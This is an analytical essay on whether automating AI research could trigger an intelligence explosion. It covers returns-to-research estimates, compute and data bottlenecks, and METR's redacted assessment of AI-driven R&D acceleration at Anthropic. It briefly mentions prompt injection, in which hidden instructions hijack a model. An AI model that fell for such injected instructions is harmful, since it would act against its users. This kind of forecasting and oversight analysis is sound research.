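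Naam says he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He would take a runaway more seriously if researchers made a conceptual breakthrough that produced accelerating returns, or found a way for large teams of agents to solve much harder problems. A single doubling in the speed of progress doesn't establish either. If progress settles at the new speed, Naam will have missed an acceleration but been right that it wouldn't run away. He will have been wrong about both if the speed keeps doubling and each doubling takes less time than the last.

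## Whether AI discoveries get harder faster than AI gets better at making them

Naam and the people who expect an intelligence explosion agree that improvements to AI get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but they disagree about whether better AI can make up for this. Tom Davidson and three co-authors explain in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that growth falls toward zero as ideas get harder to find, while AI that can do research pushes growth up. When AI does all the research, the outcome depends mainly on the returns to research, *r*.

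### The condition for acceleration

Let *S* be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets from each chip. Let *C* be all the effort that has gone into improving the software so far. Then:

*S* = *C*^*r*

If *r* is 1, doubling the total effort doubles efficiency. If *r* is 0.5, doubling efficiency requires quadrupling the total effort. For any *r*, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the doubling before it.

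Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates twice as fast. The time needed for each doubling therefore changes by this factor:

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. A LessWrong summary of Davidson's work, *The AI explosion might never happen*, calls the second case a "software fizzle". The table assumes the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient.

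| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35 percent longer | 43 months | About 160 months |
| 1 | The same | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 1 month | About 19 months |
| 2 | 29 percent shorter | 4 days | About 10 months |

This calculation assumes that research effort is the only input. Researchers also need chips for experiments, a possible bottleneck that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu study in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

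In the first year, the starting speed matters more than whether *r* is slightly above or below 1. If *r* is 0.7, the first three doublings take about 12 and a half months, so software becomes eight times as efficient in roughly a year. It becomes 16 times as efficient if *r* is 1 and about 32 times if *r* is 1.2. Algorithms have recently improved about threefold a year, so all three cases would look like a sharp acceleration at first. The slowdown in the 0.7 case would only become clear later.

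If *r* stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over ten months. Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this kind of growth is impossible unless the time each round of research takes rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each round takes a month, however good the AI is, and the rounds multiply efficiency by 2, then 4, then 8. Efficiency would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite. Eth and Davidson's example of training runs that keep halving in length avoids this limit only by assuming that the halving can continue.

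### Estimates of *r* from past research

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb concluded that ideas were getting harder for human researchers to find everywhere they looked, according to the think tank EIG. EIG also notes that inventors' share of the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth lagged.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, calculate that the Bloom group's central estimate for the American economy implies an *r* of about 0.32. At that value, doubling productivity takes almost nine times the total research effort. If AI software had the same *r*, each doubling in the example above would take more than four times as long as the one before.

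Ideas can get harder to find even when *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency needs 78 percent more effort than the one before. Progress still accelerates because the AI workforce doubles in the meantime.

Software might also differ from the rest of the economy, so Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for five areas of software. They used an equation in which progress speeds up as effort increases and slows down as efficiency rises. For the American economy and the chess program Stockfish, they had enough data to look for the values that best fit the history. For the other four software areas, they had only an average rate of progress over several years, so they started with a very wide range of possible values and used that rate to narrow it.

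| Field and period | Measure of effort | Central estimate of *r* | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy, 1948–2014 | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | Tests of the program | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
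| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Programs that solve logic problems (SAT solvers), 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges for the economy and Stockfish are rough conversions of standard errors of 0.06 and 0.15.

Four of the five software estimates are above 1. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, think the empirical evidence suggests that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Epoch's economic model, described in *GATE* (2025), uses 1.25 to summarize the software results and allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in a related parameter.

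These estimates make an *r* above 1 plausible, but they are weak evidence for it. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and its measure of progress is very indirect. Erdil and colleagues started from a paper that found algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware. Since hardware had doubled in efficiency about every two years, they assumed the software had too.

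The result for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under a set of constraints, depends a lot on the starting assumptions. The researchers' middle value for *r* was 1 before they saw any data and 1.08 afterwards, though the data greatly narrowed the range around it.

Stockfish has by far the best data on software, with 255 measurements of progress. Its estimate is below 1, but the difference isn't statistically significant, so the data don't rule out acceleration. The study also measures effort in an unusual way, by counting tests, which reveals little about what would happen if the number of programmers doubled and the number of tests stayed the same.

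### Why a few years of data can't settle it

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, *r* is 1. If efficiency triples each year but effort only doubles, *r* is about 1.6. If effort grows fivefold instead, *r* is about 0.7.

The answer therefore depends on whose effort researchers count. For a chess program, they could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and that gives a lower *r*. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of effort predicted progress significantly better than ignoring effort altogether, so the data couldn't show which measure to use.

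Erdil and colleagues found only weak evidence in American data that research effort, as the Bloom group measured it, affected productivity at all. Productivity and research had both risen so steadily that their correlation was 0.974. The 67 years of data were about as useful as three for separating the effect of extra researchers from the effect of harder ideas. The estimate of 0.25 looks precise only if we assume that research effort affects productivity.

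Dividing the growth rates can also mislead when a field isn't growing steadily. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and its tests by 23 percent, which gives an *r* of 2.4, almost three times the better estimate of 0.83. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions. With only two or three years of data, one such jump could determine whether the estimate of *r* is above or below 1.

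Language models also have a short history, and the estimates of their algorithmic progress listed by Cunningham and colleagues range from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, to tenfold a year for all stages together. If research effort triples each year, the lower estimate implies an *r* of 0.83 and the higher one an *r* of 2.1. In the worked example, ten doublings would take about five years at the lower *r* and about ten months at the higher one.

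### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1 because they estimated that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year. They then asked how much AI would have to improve today's research teams, which still include people, for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

They measured AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their figures imply that a doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If *r* is 1, research effort has to double whenever software efficiency doubles, so it has to grow about 15 percent for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

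The real gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about half instead of doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues think even this estimate is too high, partly because the engineers probably overestimated the gain and labor is only one part of research.

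Their conclusion depends heavily on *r*. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15 percent per point to about 7 percent. The same survey would then suggest that the loop was already strong enough.

An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. If AI made engineers twice as productive over the first 12 points and doubled their productivity again over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but each of the last four points would have added about 17 percent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing.

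Other evidence suggests that *r* may be below 1. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that work makes up a large part of research effort, effort is growing much faster than threefold a year. Unless algorithmic progress has sped up just as much, *r* must be lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

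In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the paper's calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They think the most uncertain link is the extent to which better models speed up algorithmic progress, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam puts the loop much further from the threshold, at a fifth to a tenth of the required strength. If *r* is 1, doubling software efficiency would then raise research effort by only 7 to 15 percent.

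The choice of survey could explain much of the gap between the two estimates. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, rather than four times. If those figures replace the fourfold gain, the loop has to become about 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range. This comparison is rough because the survey covered different workers and wasn't designed to measure the effect of those 16 points.

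The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. They found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress required more research spending than the last. They estimated an economic model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but it doesn't show that *r* is below 1, because *r* depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

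### What changes when AI does all the research

Eth and Davidson could accept all these estimates of today's loop, because their argument is about future systems that handle the whole research cycle. They acknowledge that current systems struggle with longer and less well-defined tasks. To compare current and future systems, suppose research effort grows in proportion to *S*^*e*, where *e* measures how strongly effort responds to better software. Progress then accelerates if *r* × *e* is greater than 1.

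| Case | *e* | Rise in research effort when efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all the research, as in the worked example | 1 | 100 percent |
| Today's teams, from Cunningham and colleagues' fourfold gain | About 0.6 | About 50 percent |
| Today's teams, if Naam is right and *r* is 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 7 to 15 percent |

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of *r* is close to the threshold for a fully automated loop. Their result differs from Forethought's mainly because they use a lower *e*, measured while people still do much of the work. If their *r* is right, full automation could move the loop from well below the threshold to roughly at it.

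Even then, *e* might not be exactly 1. Better software can make AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous, which would raise *e*. If *e* were 1.5, progress would accelerate with any *r* above about 0.67, so even the Stockfish estimate would be high enough. A shortage of chips for experiments would lower *e*. If *e* were 0.5, *r* would have to be above 2, and only the SAT solver estimate is that high among Erdil and colleagues' central estimates.

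Naam disagrees with Forethought about the future as well as the present, and doubts that even full automation would produce a runaway. He argues that larger teams of agents bring sharply diminishing returns. Estimates of *r* based on the number of human researchers already account for people duplicating each other's work, but copies of the same model may think more alike than people do. If they duplicate each other's work more often, those estimates are too optimistic about AI.

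*r* and *e* could also change during an explosion. Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026). AI agents can cheaply try many prompts and tools for an existing model, so they may find those improvements quickly. The first stage of training is harder to improve because testing whether a change will work at full scale is expensive.

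Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a short burst of growth instead of a lasting explosion. Suppose a model needs two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the computation used by that process, the total falls only by half. Researchers who measured *r* during the burst might find it well above 1, then see progress slow once the easy improvements ran out.

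An *r* below 1 wouldn't rule out an explosion driven partly by better chips and more research spending. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek find two effects that can offset diminishing returns. Progress in one field can make research in another more productive, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. Automation also raises economic output, which can pay for more research.

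The second effect can start inside a single company, because a better model brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, software research alone provides a little under 60 percent of the feedback needed for acceleration, so loops like this one would have to supply the rest. The researchers expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly, so an explosion that depended on them would probably take longer than one driven by software alone.

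## Whether computing power, experiments and data limit automated research

A company that replaced 1,000 human researchers with 100,000 equally good automated ones would still have the same number of chips to test their ideas. AI companies already use most of their research chips for such tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model.

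Researchers also have to wait for results. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

### How labor and chips combine

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Let *L* be research labor and *K* experiment compute, both equal to 1 today and equally important. If the elasticity is 1, a case called Cobb–Douglas, labor and chips substitute for each other fairly well:

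speed of progress = √(*L* × *K*)

If the elasticity is one half, they are strong complements, meaning that extra labor is of little use without extra chips:

speed of progress = 2*LK* / (*L* + *K*)

If labor rises tenfold while compute stays fixed, progress becomes 3.2 times as fast in the Cobb–Douglas case and 1.8 times as fast when labor and compute are strong complements. If labor rises a hundredfold, progress becomes 10 times as fast in the first case and 1.98 times as fast in the second.

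The second formula describes a project that needs six months of thinking followed by six months of experiments. Researchers who think ten times as fast finish in 6.6 months instead of 12. Even if they think infinitely fast, the experiments still take six months, so the project can never go more than twice as fast.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
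| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

This makes an intelligence explosion harder to sustain. In the Cobb–Douglas case with equal weights, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only 41 percent, so progress accelerates only if the returns to research, *r*, are above 2. Ho and Whitfill think compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, which would raise the threshold to 3. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's own central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. With an elasticity below 1, extra labor eventually adds almost nothing, and the explosion stops even if *r* is high.

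### Opposite answers from the same companies

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If compute is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have responded by using far more of it per employee.

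Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58. At that value, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee when the price of compute halves relative to wages. Labor could then replace chips so easily that a fixed supply of chips wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

In their second estimate, they counted experiments close in size to the largest training runs instead of raw compute. If a company's research compute and largest training run both grow tenfold, it can't run any more of these near-frontier experiments than before. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

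The results conflict because calculations became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If they were buying calculations, they were switching to the cheaper input, which suggests that compute could replace labor. If they were buying near-frontier experiments, they were spending more on them even as the price rose fastest, which suggests that they couldn't do without those experiments.

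The data can't show which measure is right, and they have other serious problems. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research to training compute, which was one to three for OpenAI in 2024 and came from a news report. They applied it to every company in every year, which in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio did change. The one-to-three ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments that year, although the two sources may separate research from training differently.

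Work published in 2026 hasn't settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute or, as a less expensive option, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They think the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't know whether that condition holds.

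Thomas Kwa guesses in a note for METR (2026) that making researchers about 3.5 times as productive would double the overall pace of research and development. This is close to the Cobb–Douglas case with equal weights, where 3.5 times the labor gives 1.9 times the speed.

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* studies a different bottleneck, the research tasks that AI can't yet do. He assumed an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, so the unautomated ones hold back the rest. In his model, an explosion requires AI to take over the remaining tasks fast enough and the AI labor supplied by each chip to grow fast enough. On a scale where 1 is the threshold for each condition, his central estimates were 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for labor per chip, and 49 percent of his simulations ended in an explosion. But the model leaves out the chips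 needed for experiments and training, and including them would probably lower that percentage.

### Getting more from each experiment

Tom Davidson gives the most detailed reply to the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates for other industries imply a maximum speed-up of about 2 to 100 times. One estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity of substitution at about 0.7, which limits the speed-up to about sixfold. Davidson finds a limit below tenfold implausible for AI and expects an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1.

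One of his reasons is that factory data measure the effect of having more workers, while AI researchers could also become smarter. In a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times. The factory data also cover only about a twofold change in labor relative to capital, so extending them to a thousandfold change is very speculative, and the uncertainty could favor either side.

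Davidson also thinks researchers with limited chips could run smaller experiments and predict how the results would scale up. In Whitfill and Wu's model, researchers who can learn from experiments a thousandth of the usual size can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether an intelligence explosion is possible. To change that, AI would have to get steadily better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

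Better choice of experiments would also help, since a researcher who can tell that an idea will fail doesn't need to test it. *TasteVal* (2026) measured this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0. In one setting, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. It used compute 1.38 times as efficiently as without this rule, but the total cost was 53 percent higher. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. Even the central estimate is far too small to make up for a hundredfold shortage of chips, though one change to one model doesn't show how much compute a far better researcher could save.

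More efficient code would let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu report that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 percent. Some such savings can't grow very large. Cunningham and colleagues note that a program already running at half of a chip's possible efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

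Davidson also argues that more efficient training algorithms increase the number of experiments as well as the number of AI researchers. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute, a company can run twice as many experiments on such models. Labor and experiments then grow together, so no fixed input holds progress back. The argument holds only if researchers can keep learning from models of that ability. If they must test ideas on the newest and largest models, each experiment gets bigger as the models improve.

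Davidson doubts that computing power, experiments and data must limit automated research. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run fewer experiments close to that size, but algorithms kept improving.

But the growth of those training runs may have produced much of the improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more compute in larger training runs, so the gains would have been smaller if the runs hadn't grown.

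In a later essay for Forethought, Davidson accepts that this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. If algorithms improved only half as fast when training compute stopped growing, *r* would halve. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* would then fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, too low for acceleration even if there were enough chips for experiments.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. In this model, halving the growth in compute also halves the growth in the time horizon. The model rules out an intelligence explosion from software alone by assumption, so its forecasts aren't evidence against one.

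Companies with few chips offer some real-world evidence of how much compute matters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that having less compute makes experiments harder to run. Such companies might keep up even if chips are essential, because they can copy ideas that others have already tested or train on the output of other companies' models. A leading company in an intelligence explosion would have nobody ahead of it to copy.

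In his 2025 essay, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent after allowing for compute bottlenecks. By an explosion he meant an increase in effective training compute of at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. He thought a chip shortage would probably matter little until late in the process. Judging by the table, it would matter earlier, because with an elasticity of 0.83, a thousand times the labor gives a tenfold speed-up instead of a 32-fold one.

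### What AI can learn without waiting for the world

Automated researchers could also run short of training data. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 new internet text will arrive too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress. Companies already make up for part of this shortage by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Patel argued that much of AI research can be checked the same way.

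Other parts of the work are harder to practice. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy organization GovAI, lists research taste, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. He argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he thinks AI companies would need months of recordings and their first attempt to use them would fail. He expects such delays to add several years to a takeoff.

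Companies can pay experts to build more practice tasks, but there may not be enough experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that tasks for resisting prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, require specialists in attacking AI systems. The supply of these specialists is limited, and he warned that companies that try to go too fast will "just produce slop".

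Davidson replies in his essay on data for Forethought that AI could become able to learn from much less data. Today's language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person takes in over a lifetime. He expects automated researchers to find a better learning method using digital tasks, then apply it elsewhere. The method that trained DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, worked for both chess and Go, even though a program trained on chess can't play Go. Reed doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing a fundamentally new learning method.

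Davidson expects two slowdowns. The first would come from AI's own inventions. Today's models learned how the transformer works from millions of explanations and programs written by people, but no such material would exist for a design that AI had just invented. The second would come when AI passed the best human experts. Companies can now improve their training data by hiring better experts, but after that point AI would have to produce better examples than any person could.

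Davidson thinks neither would stop progress from accelerating, because both make every later step harder by about the same proportion. If one step would otherwise have taken four months and the next one month, they might take six months and six weeks. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion.

His argument fails if the delay grows with each step. A computer can check a program in seconds, but it takes ten years to find out whether a ten-year business plan worked. If smarter AI needs practice on longer plans, feedback will take longer as AI improves. Research on algorithms may avoid this problem because its experiments are shorter. Economics and medicine probably can't avoid it entirely, and an AI must surpass experts in those fields too before it counts as a superintelligence.

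More efficient learning therefore reduces how much feedback an AI needs, but each result still takes as long to arrive. Davidson thinks collecting enough data on ordinary jobs could be quick. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share their data, but he guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

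He is less confident about the period before AI can do AI research by itself. Training on problems whose answers can be checked still seems to improve other skills only modestly, so companies may have to build practice tasks for most of what a researcher does. This could considerably delay the start of an intelligence explosion. But if the interval between human-level and superhuman AI begins when AI matches human researchers, the delay would postpone that interval without lengthening it.

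### Training time and chip supply

Large training runs can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson propose avoiding this delay by continuing to improve an existing model and by shortening the runs. Chan and colleagues don't know how much of the delay companies could avoid this way.

The supply of chips takes longer to expand. The world's total AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that much faster growth in production would require dramatic economic changes. But the leading developers' own AI work probably uses less than half of the world's AI compute, so a company with enough money could take over some of the other chips without waiting for new factories.

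Automated researchers would also compete with their own experiments for chips, since every chip that runs an AI researcher is unavailable for testing ideas.

Extra chips matter most if labor and compute are strong complements. With ten times today's labor and 3.3 times today's experiment compute, research would go about five times as fast if the elasticity is one half, and 5.7 times as fast in the Cobb–Douglas case. At that level of labor, one year of growth in the chip supply would therefore remove most of the difference between the two cases. With a hundred times today's labor and the same 3.3-fold increase in compute, research would go 6.4 times as fast if the elasticity is one half, and 18 times as fast in the Cobb–Douglas case.

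## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies have claimed for some time that their models speed up their own research, but outsiders had seen little of the evidence. Outsiders learned much more on 5 November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

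The main evidence METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic builds it with a statistical model that estimates the ability of each AI and the difficulty of each benchmark together. To look for an acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then compares their slopes.

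METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

METR's result ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how it analyzed the data. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR gave for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

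METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. The German translation of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives their reasoning. Progress depends heavily on growth in compute, and ideas get harder to find, so a large speed-up would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. Most of the team came to believe in the speed-up after seeing Anthropic's data, though some disagreement remained. Their change of mind is more convincing because it went against their expectations, but outsiders can't tell which data persuaded them.

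METR guessed that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

METR looked for anything that might stop further progress over the next 12 months, including shortages of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute and data. It found no significant obstacle, but it wasn't confident in this finding because its understanding of these possible limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

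The report also lists ways the estimate could be wrong. It could be too high, because AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. But some growth rates may have risen again recently, and AECI has sometimes understated how much a new model changes real work, so the estimate could also be too low. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of its benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

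### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, measures of the steps between AI use and better models, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The full report was about 100 pages long.

METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter, though, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the evidence.

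Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods, but it is less convincing for withholding the size of an effect, since a rival would learn little about how to train a model from a graph that doesn't show what caused the effect.

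British members of Parliament also asked for the missing evidence, but Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, told the chair of the House of Commons business committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

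Three other details affect how much to trust the assessment. Partway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety work and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

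In one case, readers can compare a public statement by Anthropic with the private version. In its public risk report of August, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company put the speed-up just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

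The public statement was strictly true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.2 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Why the public trend looks smoother

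Released models showed much less acceleration as of autumn 2026. In Epoch AI's data to the start of September, the highest public ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, which is slightly above the trend but far less than double it.

Part of the difference is that Epoch tracks the best model from any company, while METR studied one company. Suppose the best public score rises by 15 points in a year, and a company that started the year 10 points behind catches up. Its score rises by 25 points, so it seems to have accelerated sharply even though the frontier hasn't.

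In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, looked at the jump in benchmark scores that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. He noted that Anthropic had previously lagged on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and might simply have caught up. He also suggested that Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large, and a company can't repeat an increase like that every few months.

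METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, which counts against the second explanation, at least for the year to October as a whole. Anthropic could still have been catching up by adopting methods that other companies already used.

The other part of the difference comes from models the public can't use. The document released with Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated an acceleration of 1.7. METR explained that its own estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The Indian Express gives their code names as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

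A growing delay between training and release can completely hide an acceleration. Suppose a company's internal models improve by 24 points in a year, but the delay before release grows from two months to six. The public sees only eight months' worth of that improvement, or 16 points. If the company had improved by 16 points the previous year with a constant delay, the public would see the same gain in both years, even though the company's research had become 50 percent faster.

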